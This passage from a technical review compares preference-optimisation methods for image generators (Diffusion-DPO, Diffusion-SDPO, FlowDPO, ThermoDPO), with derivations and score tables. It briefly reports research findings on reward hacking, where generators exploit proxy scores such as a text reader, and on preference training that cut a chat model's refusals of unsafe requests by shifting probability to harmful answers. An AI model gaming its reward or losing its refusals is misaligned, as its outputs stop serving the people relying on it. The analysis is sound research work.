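The bounded range rules out many runaway models before training begins. The clipping in the loss acts only on the training pairs, so clipping alone can't enforce the bound elsewhere.

In a small test, Huang and colleagues trained a summarisation model with one billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline:

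| Beta | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared method | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, in the top row, the difference between the methods is within the margin of error. A small beta or long training degrades the new method much less than it degrades DPO. This is partly expected because the new method applies an additional penalty at equal beta. The evidence that the new method is more robust to bad settings is stronger than the evidence that it has higher peak performance.

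Adapting the method to image generators takes more than swapping one function, because the chi-squared loss needs the probability ratio as well as its logarithm. DPO needs only the logarithm, which Diffusion-DPO estimates from a single noise level. Exponentiating that noisy estimate to get the ratio distorts it. If the true log-ratio is 0 and the estimates are +3 or −3 equally often, the logarithms average to the correct 0, but the ratios average to about 10 instead of 1. Exponentiating would also magnify the errors from replacing the model's own chains with noised images. An image version would need a much steadier estimate, for instance from many noise levels and draws for each pair, and even then Huang and colleagues' guarantee would not cover the approximation.

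## Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human preference pairs: the model gets worse at both images

Fu and colleagues saw both denoising errors rise when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a fairly small open-weights generator from 2022, with the Diffusion-DPO loss on Pick-a-Pic v2. They ran 2,000 updates of 2,048 pairs each, or between four and five passes through the dataset.

Fu and colleagues plotted the model's denoising error on each image in a pair, relative to the frozen base model's error. The gap between the two images widened as intended, but both errors rose, with the rejected image's rising faster than the preferred image's. Images sampled every 500 updates became oversaturated and distorted.

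This decline doesn't show up in the loss, which depends only on the difference between the changes in the two images' errors. The loss is the same whether the winner's error rises by 0.02 and the loser's by 0.10, or the winner's falls by 0.04 and the loser's rises by 0.04.

A model's own pictures can improve for a while even as its error on the winners rises. In a longer run, scores from two automatic predictors of human preference, HPS v2 and PickScore, first rose and then levelled off or fell. This is possible because the error measures how well the model reconstructs particular images, many of them from other generators, rather than how good its own pictures are. The error curves are therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of quality.

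### How one update raises both errors

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, describe the Diffusion-DPO gradient as ordinary training on the winner combined with reversed training on the loser. Let $a$ be the gradient of the winner's error with respect to the network's weights, $b$ the gradient of the loser's error, and $\lambda$ the weight on the loser, which is 1 in Diffusion-DPO. An update of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(a-\lambda b)$. If the step is small, the errors change by

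$$\Delta e(w) \approx -\eta\,(\|a\|^2 - \lambda\,a\cdot b), \qquad \Delta e(l) \approx -\eta\,(a\cdot b - \lambda\,\|b\|^2).$$

The inner product $a\cdot b$ is positive when a change that helps the network denoise one image also helps with the other. This is plausible for two pictures of the same prompt at the same noise level. Raising the loser's error then undoes part of what the network has learned about the winner. At $\lambda=1$, the winner's error rises if $a\cdot b$ is larger than $\|a\|^2$. Since $a\cdot b$ is at most $\|a\|\,\|b\|$, this can happen only if the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's.

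For example, take $\|a\|^2=1$, $\|b\|^2=4$, $a\cdot b=1.5$ and $\eta=0.01$:

| Loser weight λ | Change in winner's error | Change in loser's error | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.005 | +0.025 | +0.020 |
| 0.67 | 0 | +0.012 | +0.012 |
| 0.30 | −0.0055 | −0.003 | +0.0025 |
| 0 | −0.010 | −0.015 | −0.005 |

Giving the loser full weight widens the gap between the two errors fastest, but it also raises both, as in the training curves. At a weight of 0.30, both errors fall and the gap still widens a little. Ignoring the loser narrows the gap, because training on the winner alone reduces the loser's error even more than the winner's.

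*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives the same condition for DPO on text. When $a\cdot b$ lies between the two squared lengths, the winner and loser both become less likely if the loser's gradient is longer, and more likely if the winner's is. In the paper's language models, the loser's gradient was often longer.

The problem may reinforce itself with denoising errors, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. Each increase in the loser's error therefore tends to lengthen $b$. The sigmoid weight in the loss shrinks the winner's and the loser's contributions by the same factor, so it doesn't correct this.

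### A safe weight for the loser

The remedy that Fu and colleagues propose, Diffusion-SDPO, turns the loser's gradient down when it would harm the winner. (An unrelated method based on importance sampling is also called SDPO.) Requiring $\Delta e(w)\le 0$ gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|a\|^2}{a\cdot b} \quad\text{when } a\cdot b>0,$$

and any positive weight is safe when $a\cdot b$ is zero or negative. In the example the limit is 0.67. At exactly this limit the gap can't narrow, because its change is $\eta\,(\|a\|^2\|b\|^2-(a\cdot b)^2)/(a\cdot b)$, which is never negative.

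Calculating the limit requires separate gradients for the winner and the loser over all the network's weights. On one graphics processor, this raised the time per update from 184 to 314 seconds and the peak memory from 57.1 to 63.3 gigabytes. The standard version of Diffusion-SDPO therefore uses gradients with respect to the network's output. For half the squared error, such a gradient is simply the predicted noise minus the true noise, which training has already computed. Writing $g^w$ and $g^l$ for these two error vectors, the weight is

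$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1, and set to 1 when $g^w\cdot g^l$ is not positive. It multiplies only the loser's gradient and leaves the value of the loss unchanged.

The slack $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1, compensates for the difference between the two kinds of gradient. Let $\rho$ be the exact limit divided by $\|g^w\|^2/(g^w\cdot g^l)$. When both inner products are positive, the approximate weight is safe only if $1-\mu\le\rho$. Training never computes $\rho$, so the developer must choose $\mu$ by trial. Fu and colleagues suggest raising it if the winner's error rises and lowering it if the gap stops widening. They used 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 on the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

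The guarantee that the winner's error won't rise depends on several assumptions:

- Steps are small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Where the error surface curves sharply, the winner's error can still rise.
- The output errors are a good guide to the weight gradients. If the output errors point in different directions but the weight gradients agree, the method gives the loser full weight when it should not.
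- Each update uses one pair. In practice an update averages over 2,048 pairs, and a change that is safe for one winner can harm another.

Approximating the loser's weight with output gradients worked about as well as computing it exactly with weight gradients. The HPS scores on the HPS v2 test prompts were 0.2827 and 0.2828, respectively. The loser's weight also followed a similar curve during training in both versions, although Fu and colleagues used a different slack for each. Giving the loser a constant, reduced weight achieved about 70% of the improvement without measuring how the gradients align, scoring 0.2803 compared with 0.2743 for plain Diffusion-DPO.

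With the safeguard, the winner's error fell early and stayed low. The loser's error also fell, but by less, so the gap kept widening, as in the 0.30 row of the table.

### Scores on four generators

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several automatic scores, again on the HPS v2 prompts:

| Model | HPS v2 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
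| Base model | 0.2697 | 0.2088 | 5.49 | −0.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2743 | 0.2131 | 5.66 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2827 | 0.2174 | 5.87 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.2838 | 0.2168 | 5.79 | 0.66 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO beats the base model on every score in the table, which seems at odds with the degraded samples, but its scores probably come from a different run from the one in the training curves. Fu and colleagues scored the developers' released model where there was one, and Diffusion-DPO has a public release for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table is good evidence that the safeguarded model scores higher than that release, but it doesn't measure how much harm the rising errors did.

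Fine-tuning on the winning images alone does about as well as the safeguarded method, Diffusion-SDPO, scoring higher on two metrics and lower on the other two. The losing images therefore seem to add little on this generator, and Diffusion-SDPO may do well largely because it comes closer to ordinary training on good images.

The results on SDXL count against that explanation. Fine-tuning on winners lowered its HPS score from 0.2900 to 0.2883, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.2927 and the safeguarded version to 0.2938. Li and colleagues found the same reversal in their own comparison, where fine-tuning beat Diffusion-DPO on the smaller model but fell below the base model on SDXL. They point out that many images in Pick-a-Pic come from weaker generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. SDXL can therefore get worse by imitating the winners, but it can still learn what people prefer by comparing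 them with the losers.

The safeguard's advantage over plain Diffusion-DPO is also much smaller on SDXL. In head-to-head comparisons scored by HPS v2, the safeguarded model won 79% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 53% on SDXL. Li and colleagues count 400 prompts in the test set, so chance alone could move a win rate by about five percentage points. The safeguarded SDXL model won more clearly on PickScore, at 65%, but did slightly worse than the plain one on aesthetic score.

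Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, shows little sign of damage from plain DPO. Training on about 33,000 pairs raised its HPS score from 0.2986 to 0.2997 and lowered its GenEval score, which covers objects, counts and positions, from 0.89 to 0.88. The safeguarded version scored 0.3082 on HPS, stayed at 0.89 on GenEval, and improved slightly on two image-editing benchmarks.

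The clearest damage occurred on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching generator with 12 billion parameters. Plain Diffusion-DPO reduced its HPS score from 0.2889 to 0.2467 and its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, both scores stayed close to the base model's. The safeguarded version kept the original learning rate and reached 0.2991 on HPS and 0.71 on GenEval. However, Fu and colleagues report no results for learning rates between these two, so plain Diffusion-DPO might also have improved the model with a better-tuned rate.

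In the FLUX.1-dev run, the protection came mostly from the hand-picked slack rather than from the measured alignment of the errors. Fu and colleagues set the slack to 0.99 and got a typical loser weight of about 0.1. Without slack, the formula would have given about 10, which clipping reduces to 1, the same weight as in plain Diffusion-DPO.

All the preference results come from automatic scores, and PickScore was fitted to choices from Pick-a-Pic, so it is not an independent check on training with those pairs. Fu and colleagues also don't report how varied the images are, so training could have raised the scores while making the output more repetitive.

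### Likelihood displacement in language models

Researchers had already found a similar effect in language models. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the training loss improves, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

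They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the model Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, averaged over ten runs, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained probability. In a larger experiment, they trained a chat version of the model on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

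Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two responses the network represents similarly. Their similarity score sums the network's internal features over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the winner's sum. This has the same form as $a\cdot b-\|a\|^2$, the quantity that determines whether an image generator gets worse at the winner. Removing the most similar pairs from the refusal data prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a fine-tuning term on the winners.

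Displacement in image models closely resembles displacement in language models, but it is harder to trace. In a language model, one can look up which words gained the probability that "Sure" lost. Denoising errors don't show which images gained probability, so the distorted samples are the best evidence that the displacement in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was harmful.

*Reg-DPO* (2025) gives the same diagnosis for video generators. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes related behaviour in language models, where both probabilities tend to approach zero.

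*ACPO* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, provides weaker evidence. Under DPO, the winner's implicit reward (beta times its log-ratio) rose and then fell to about +2, while the loser's fell to −25. Implicit reward starts at zero, so the winner still ended up more likely than at the start. This doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement.

### Other remedies, and losers that become more likely

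DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, adds a penalty when the winner becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Above that level it behaves like DPO, so the winner can lose earlier gains without penalty. Diffusion-SDPO is instead designed to keep every update from making the winner less likely. In Fu and colleagues' own implementation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPO-Positive scored 0.2780 on HPS, between plain Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-SDPO. They argue that DPO-Positive's rule suits language models better than diffusion models, though a better-tuned implementation might also narrow the gap with Diffusion-SDPO.

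Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2025), in *SEE-DPO*, address the loss of variety by adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. With strength $\gamma$, the ideal model becomes

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/(1+\gamma)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta(1+\gamma)}\right).$$

The exponent flattens the reference distribution, and the larger divisor weakens the reward. In the three-image example at $\beta=0.2$, setting $\gamma=3$ changes the ideal probabilities from 0.990, 0.007 and 0.003 to about 0.65, 0.19 and 0.16. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 alone would give 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so most of the change in this example comes from the weaker reward. The flattening mainly helps C, the image the base model produced least often. This is risky for a real generator because the images a base model rarely produces include many bad ones.

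The entropy term doesn't stop both errors from rising, because the loss still depends only on the difference between the model's errors on the winning and losing images. Even so, Shekhar and colleagues report that on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the HPS score rose from 0.262 with Diffusion-DPO to 0.273 with the entropy term, and the average pixel difference between images for the same prompt rose from 0.374 to 0.430. Pixel differences alone are weak evidence of variety, since noise increases them too, but people in a ten-participant study also rated the images as more varied.

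Shekhar and colleagues' measurements are mixed on whether plain Diffusion-DPO reduces variety. The pixel difference was 0.3736, almost the same as the base model's 0.3745, but a measure of structural similarity between images rose from 0.210 to 0.241, which indicates less variety. Shekhar and colleagues also saw none of the early overfitting that affected two related methods, and suggest that the large set of human-labelled pairs protected Diffusion-DPO. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that plain Diffusion-DPO gradually degrades both quality and diversity.

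In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues found that the loser can become more likely during training, which seems to directly contradict the training curves. They studied D3PO, a relative of DPO that generates its own pairs, uses an automatic score to choose the winner, and compares the probabilities of individual denoising steps. With three different scores as the reward, the loser's log-ratio to the reference model kept rising.

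Their method, RDPO, adds a penalty when the losing image becomes more likely than under the reference model, and also changes how it scores intermediate steps. Adding only the penalty to D3PO raised the aesthetic score from 6.46 to 7.33 on animal prompts. That score was also the training reward, so the increase doesn't rule out reward hacking. A very strong penalty made training collapse.

Fu and colleagues' findings are compatible with Wu and colleagues', because the gap can widen in both cases. Under Yuan and colleagues' condition, the outcome depends on which gradient is longer.

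Drift can make both the winner and the loser less likely partly because the images in Pick-a-Pic don't come from the model being trained. When a model generates its own pairs, the average log-ratio over all its samples is its KL divergence from the reference, which grows as the model drifts. Unless winners and losers are very far apart, the losers' log-ratio rises too.

The two remedies can conflict. Diffusion-SDPO lowered the denoising error on losers as well as winners, and a penalty like RDPO's would limit that change. If the losers are merely the less attractive of two decent pictures, making them more likely may do no harm, especially for a weak generator. If people rejected them because they were violent or otherwise unsafe, the developer needs to make sure that the losers become less likely, not just that the gap between winners and losers widens.

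## When samples leave the data: a toy surface and a text-rendering test

Users see what a model draws from pure noise, and denoising errors on training pairs don't show that. Real pictures are hard to check because nobody can write down the set of all good images. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with made-up points in three-dimensional space, where a formula defines the good outputs, and then looks for the same damage in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

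### Images as a thin surface

An image made of randomly coloured pixels will almost certainly look like static, because recognisable pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. According to the manifold hypothesis, these pictures lie close to a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than that space, like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. Moving along the surface changes one plausible picture into another, for example by turning a dog's head, while moving off it produces flaws such as smeared fur.

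Han and colleagues use the base model's support, meaning the set of images it can produce, as a practical substitute for this surface. Manifold drift occurs when the fine-tuned model produces images outside that set. This is narrower than drift in general. A model that stops drawing terriers and draws only poodles has drifted, but its images are still on the surface.

The ideal solution of the KL-regularised objective stays within the base model's support because it only reweights images that the base model already produces. But a flow model can't reweight images directly. It moves each noise sample along learned velocities to a finished image, and training changes those velocities. This shifts the finished images, and nothing in the network keeps them on the surface.

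The definition doesn't strictly fit a real generator, because flow models and models that add noise while sampling both give every image a nonzero density, even if it is negligible. The definition is still useful if "outside" refers to images the base model almost never produces.

Han and colleagues analyze a single gradient step for one fixed starting noise, assuming that the base model maps this noise to an endpoint on a smooth surface. The step moves that endpoint slightly. They prove that if the movement has any component at right angles to the surface, the endpoint leaves the surface for every small enough step size.

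A circle of radius 1 shows why. Suppose a step moves the topmost point sideways by 0.01 and outwards by 0.001. The circle curves down by only 0.00005 over that sideways distance, so the point ends up outside it. Halving the step halves the outward movement but quarters the circle's drop, so smaller steps don't help.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for leaving the surface but doesn't show that every FlowDPO update meets it. It also applies to any loss, including ordinary training on good images. Since a high-dimensional space has many directions off the surface, most updates probably have some component along them. Whether later updates bring the samples back matters more than whether a single update moves them off.

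Han and colleagues give an informal reason for singling out FlowDPO. The squared error on winners has a minimum, and a model at that minimum generates points like the winners. FlowDPO also subtracts the squared error on losers, so it favours wrong predictions for them. Those predictions can be wrong by any amount and in any direction, including off the surface.

### Two bumps and a dip

The toy surface is a strip 10 units long and 2 units wide, with two bumps and a dip between them. Points within 1 unit of a bump's centre along the strip are preferred, and points within 1 unit of the dip's centre are dispreferred. The preferred regions cover 40% of the strip's length and the dispreferred region covers 20%.

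Han and colleagues first trained a small flow-matching network to generate points on this surface. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps with each method, using winners from the bumps and losers from the dip, and drew 10,000 samples from each fine-tuned model. A sample counts as preferred if its position along the strip is correct, whatever its height. It counts as on the surface if it lies over the strip and within 0.15 units of the correct height.

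Each cell below gives the percentage of samples in the preferred regions, followed by the percentage on the surface:

| Method | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO | 92.0 / 0 | 76.7 / 3.2 | 43.4 / 88.2 | 41.8 / 88.3 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 51.7 / 87.4 | 43.8 / 84.3 | 41.9 / 89.1 | 40.7 / 88.4 |
| FlowDPO with training on winners | 91.7 / 88.5 | 87.1 / 85.6 | 53.9 / 87.5 | 47.9 / 87.9 |
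| Chi-squared method | 92.7 / 0 | 80.3 / 0.8 | 43.0 / 88.4 | 41.1 / 88.2 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 66.1 / 21.6 | 47.8 / 53.6 | 42.2 / 91.3 | 40.9 / 91.3 |
| Linear-DPO | 78.7 / 41.4 | 85.8 / 78.0 | 89.3 / 56.9 | 89.6 / 44.6 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 92.7 / 92.2 | 92.0 / 91.5 | 91.2 / 92.1 | 91.9 / 92.2 |
| Winners alone (no beta) | 93.6 / 88.3 | – | – | – |

At $\beta=1$, FlowDPO moves 92% of the samples to the preferred part of the strip but leaves none at the correct height. Scoring only their position along the strip would make this look like a success. At $\beta=100$, most samples are on the surface, but only 43.4% are preferred, barely more than the 40% expected if points were spread evenly along the strip. If any settings are useful, they lie between 10 and 100, but Han and colleagues tested no values in that range.

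### Why the two anchors behave differently

At $\beta=1$, adding either a KL penalty or a term that trains on winners keeps the samples on the surface, but only 51.7% of samples are preferred with the KL penalty, compared with 91.7% with training on winners.

An exact reverse KL penalty on the finished samples would suit this problem very well. The penalty would be only $\log(1/0.4)\approx 0.92$ for moving all the probability into the preferred 40% of the surface, but infinite for putting any probability outside the support. Han and colleagues' penalty, like most practical ones, is a proxy. It measures how far the new velocities are from the reference velocities and weights every direction equally. A point at the centre of the dip has to move 2 units along the strip to reach a preferred region, but only 0.15 units up or down to leave the surface. The penalty is therefore larger for reaching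 a preferred region than for leaving the surface, and it keeps samples on the surface mainly by limiting every change to the model.

Training on winners, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, uses the ordinary flow-matching loss on the preferred points. The loss is lowest when the model generates points like them, which are both preferred and on the surface. In this experiment, training on winners alone gives 93.6% and 88.3%, and adding FlowDPO at $\beta=1$ barely changes either figure. Adding FlowDPO at $\beta=100$ reduces the preferred share to 53.9%, probably because the squared penalty inside the DPO loss grows with $\beta$ and opposes the winner term. Han and colleagues report no sweep over the strength of the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty might have allowed more useful movement.

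Shan, Fan and colleagues had already used examples as an anchor for models that control simulated robots in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024). They add the denoising loss on the original dataset, whether or not people preferred those examples, and derive this term from forward KL. They argue that it prevents unfamiliar actions better than reverse KL does. The definitions alone suggest the opposite. If 10% of a model's outputs were ones the base model could never produce, and the rest kept the base model's proportions, forward KL would be only about 0.11, while reverse KL would be infinite. The advantage more likely comes from the implementation, since forward KL becomes ordinary training on real examples, while reverse KL is only roughly estimated.

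### Three other remedies on the same surface

The chi-squared method does no better than FlowDPO here. Its theory applies to exact probability ratios, which Han and colleagues replace with an exponential of the change in denoising error. This substitute also uses only the points in the training pairs, all of which lie on the surface. Han and colleagues regard the result as specific to this setting, not as evidence against the original method.

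Fu and colleagues designed Diffusion-SDPO to keep the winner's error from rising, but with it only 21.6% of samples stay on the surface at $\beta=1$. Han and colleagues set its slack to 0.99, which almost removes the loser's gradient when the winner's and loser's error vectors point in similar directions. Otherwise, the loser's gradient keeps its full weight. The vectors have only three coordinates, so this must happen often, which may explain the weak protection.

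Li and colleagues developed Linear-DPO to address a different problem. They argue that DPO stops learning from a pair too early, because the weight on the pair shrinks rapidly once the model separates the two images. With $D$ for the change in the winner's error minus the change in the loser's, and $\bar\beta$ for beta multiplied by the usual noise-level factors, Linear-DPO uses the weight

$$u = \operatorname{clip}(0.5 + 0.2\,\bar\beta D,\ 0.01,\ 1).$$

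The weight never falls below 0.01, so every pair still contributes to training. The method also replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the model being trained.

Linear-DPO raises preference scores on images. Li and colleagues report an HPS v2 score of 0.2866 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 0.2754 for Diffusion-DPO, and 0.2924 compared with 0.2907 on SDXL. On the toy surface, however, Linear-DPO is sensitive to $\beta$, and a large $\beta$ doesn't keep it near the base model. At $\beta=500$, only 44.6% of samples are on the surface. Because the reference moves, it doesn't pull the model back to a fixed point, and the minimum weight keeps pushing the winner and loser apart.

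### ThermoDPO: an anchor inside the loss

Han and colleagues' own method, ThermoDPO, combines the preference loss with training on winners. Let $\ell_w$ be the model's squared velocity error on a noised winner, and let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be the changes in the winner's and loser's errors since the base model. The version in their experiments, ThermoDPO-weighted, minimises the average of

$$\tau\log\!\left(1+\exp\frac{\Delta_w-\Delta_l}{\tau}+\exp\frac{(1-t)^2\,\ell_w}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau=\frac{t}{\beta}.$$

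Without the last exponential, this would be a rescaled FlowDPO loss. That exponential depends on the winner's error itself, so a model can't reach a low loss by getting worse at both images. The whole expression behaves like a smoothed maximum, so the larger of the two terms gets more of the gradient.

The balance between the two terms depends strongly on the noise level. With $\beta=100$, a winner error of 0.4 and a model at the start of training, nearly all the gradient comes from the winner term at $t=0.5$. At $t=0.95$, the coefficient is about 0.32 for the gradient of the gap and only about 0.0009 for the gradient of the winner's error. With these values, ThermoDPO-weighted amounts to FlowDPO on very noisy images and training on winners on cleaner ones. The preferences then act mostly on the early sampling steps, which set the layout, while the winners guide the later steps.

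On the toy surface, 87.6% of ThermoDPO-weighted's samples at $\beta=1$ are both preferred and on the surface, compared with 83.4% for training on winners alone. Han and colleagues score each method by averaging this share with the share of all samples that are on the surface. ThermoDPO-weighted scores 0.899, winners alone 0.858, and the best FlowDPO setting 0.629. The FlowDPO score reflects very little learning, because FlowDPO still scores 0.620 at $\beta=500$, where it seems to hardly change the model.

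ThermoDPO's advantage over training on winners alone is small. When Han and colleagues trained on winners for 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, the score rose to 0.954, but they report no ThermoDPO run of that length. On a plane, a cylinder, a sphere and a saddle, the best ThermoDPO setting put at most 1.5 percentage points more samples on the surface than training on winners alone did. FlowDPO at $\beta=1$ kept between 28% and 63% of its samples on those four surfaces, so its 0% on the main surface is an extreme case.

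The theory behind ThermoDPO is also limited. Han and colleagues prove that the original, unweighted loss is at least the squared distance between the data surface and the model's one-step reconstruction of a noised winner. But the winner lies on that surface, so the error in reconstructing it satisfies the same bound on its own. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the bound applies to reconstructions of winners and gives no guarantee about samples that start from pure noise.

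One result doesn't fit Han and colleagues' analysis. The unweighted loss should approach training on winners as $\beta$ grows, but at $\beta=100$ it put only 42.5% of samples in the preferred regions, less than half the share for actual training on winners. They point out that the loss's anchor fades near the finished sample. That would explain samples missing the surface, but 88% were on it.

*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026), which applies FlowDPO to video, uses a milder anchor, a penalty that applies only when the model does worse than the reference on the preferred clip. This prevents the model from getting worse on preferred clips without training it to imitate them further.

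### Training Stable Diffusion to write legibly

For the image test, Han and colleagues generated 64 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of 1,000 prompts. They scored the images with a text reader and kept one winner and one loser per prompt. With a batch size of 128, a full run of 1,200 updates uses each pair about 150 times, compared with fewer than five in Fu and colleagues' run on Pick-a-Pic. Hu, Kong and colleagues pointed out that when each prompt has only one pair, the minimum of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model.

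The table gives text accuracy, the GenEval score for objects and counts, and the HPSv3 preference score, at guidance scales of 2.0 and 4.5. Beta is 100 for every method that uses it.

| Model | Text, 2.0 | Text, 4.5 | GenEval, 2.0 | GenEval, 4.5 | HPSv3, 2.0 | HPSv3, 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 5.38 | 8.68 |
| Winners alone | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 8.98 | 9.59 |
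| FlowDPO | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 7.18 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 6.58 | 8.58 |
| FlowDPO with training on winners | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 7.68 | 8.85 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 7.29 | 9.46 |

At guidance 4.5, FlowDPO raises text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowers GenEval from 0.63 to 0.46. Adding the KL penalty raises text accuracy further, to 0.92, and keeps GenEval at 0.62. On the toy surface, by contrast, the penalty blocked most of the movement towards the preferred regions.

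Training on winners also gives different results in the text-rendering test than in the toy experiment. It gives the best GenEval and HPSv3 scores at both guidance scales, but a text accuracy of only 0.74 at guidance 4.5. On the toy surface, resembling a winner is the same as being preferred, but a winning image has many features besides its lettering, and a model that imitates it learns all of them. Comparing the winning image with a loser from the same prompt gives a more specific signal about the text.

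Han and colleagues rank the methods by their average percentage gain over the base model at guidance 4.5, across these three scores and UnifiedReward, another automatic judge. ThermoDPO-weighted comes first with 16.0%, followed by FlowDPO with either anchor at 13.8% and imitating the winners alone at 13.1%. But the largest gains are in text accuracy, which was the training target. On the average of the other three scores, which cover skills outside that target, imitating the winners alone comes first with 9.0%, followed by ThermoDPO-weighted at 5.5%, FlowDPO with winners at 2.0% and FlowDPO with the KL penalty at −0.3%.

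This test favours imitating the winners because they came from the base model itself. Training on winners made SDXL worse when many of the images came from weaker generators, and it can also fail when the model keeps generating its own training data. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which trains the same Stable Diffusion model on fresh samples, reports that rewards collapsed almost immediately without a term for the bad samples.

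### The effect of guidance

FlowDPO looks much less harmful at guidance 2.0. Compared with the base model at the same guidance, it raises text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93 and HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18, while GenEval falls only from 0.53 to 0.49. Han and colleagues compute every percentage against the base model at guidance 4.5, so they report this 33% rise in HPSv3 as a 17% fall. Their comparison makes sense for someone choosing between finished models, since the base model works better at 4.5, but it mixes the effects of training and guidance.

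Guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. If preference training has already enlarged that difference, strong guidance enlarges it again and can overshoot. This would explain why FlowDPO's text accuracy drops from 0.93 to 0.70 as guidance increases, while the base model's rises.

A second generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, shows the same interaction. With guidance off, FlowDPO raised its GenEval score from 0.30 to 0.54 and its HPSv3 score from 0.65 to 6.70, although the pairs rewarded only legible text. With guidance on, FlowDPO lowered GenEval from 0.73 to 0.66 and HPSv3 from 9.07 to 7.88. ThermoDPO-weighted raised both scores with guidance on, to 0.78 and 9.54, but its text accuracy was lower than FlowDPO's, at 0.72 compared with 0.83.

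The benefit of the KL penalty depends on guidance too. At guidance 2.0, FlowDPO has an HPSv3 score of 6.58 with the penalty and 7.18 without it. The penalty keeps the network close to the base model's unguided velocities. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that these can be a weak reference and uses the guided base model instead. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *DiffusionNFT* reports a text accuracy of 0.12 without guidance and 0.59 with it. A model tied to the unguided velocities may therefore keep the base model's need for strong guidance.

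### Whether the images really left the surface

Han and colleagues also compared images by eye on 30 prompts. One of them judged each pair for text accuracy and visual quality, with ties allowed. ThermoDPO-weighted was competitive on text and generally won on visual quality. With 30 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about 18 percentage points, and a judge who helped develop the method may recognise its style. FlowDPO with either anchor scores close to the base model or better at guidance 4.5, but Han and colleagues saw noticeable damage in its sample images, so automatic scores may miss some of the harm.

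The models in the comparison also had different amounts of training. The selected versions took about 690 GPU hours for ThermoDPO-weighted, 509 for FlowDPO, 364 with the KL penalty, and 252 with training on winners. Some of the differences in drift may come from when each run stopped.

A larger difficulty is that nobody can observe the surface of real images. A formula shows whether a sample has left the toy surface, but the image test relies on falls in GenEval and HPSv3, which can have other causes. For example, a sharp, realistic picture of four apples fails a prompt for three but is still on the surface. The test shows that FlowDPO damaged skills outside its target. This is consistent with manifold drift, but the test can't distinguish movement off the surface from unwanted movement along it.

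Han and colleagues call manifold drift "a root cause of reward hacking" in their paper's subtitle, but He and colleagues show that hacking can happen without it, because even the ideal solution follows the proxy reward where people would disagree. A text reader might score large letters on a blank wall higher than a detailed street scene with one slightly blurred sign. A model could then produce more and more blank walls without leaving the base model's support, so keeping it on the surface wouldn't help.

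Han and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward determines how visible the drift is. A text reader scores only the text, so the rest of the picture can be obviously damaged without lowering the score. PickScore scores the whole image, so they expect drift under it to be harder to notice. Their experiments don't test this prediction, because they trained only on text pairs and only offline.

### Treating directions differently

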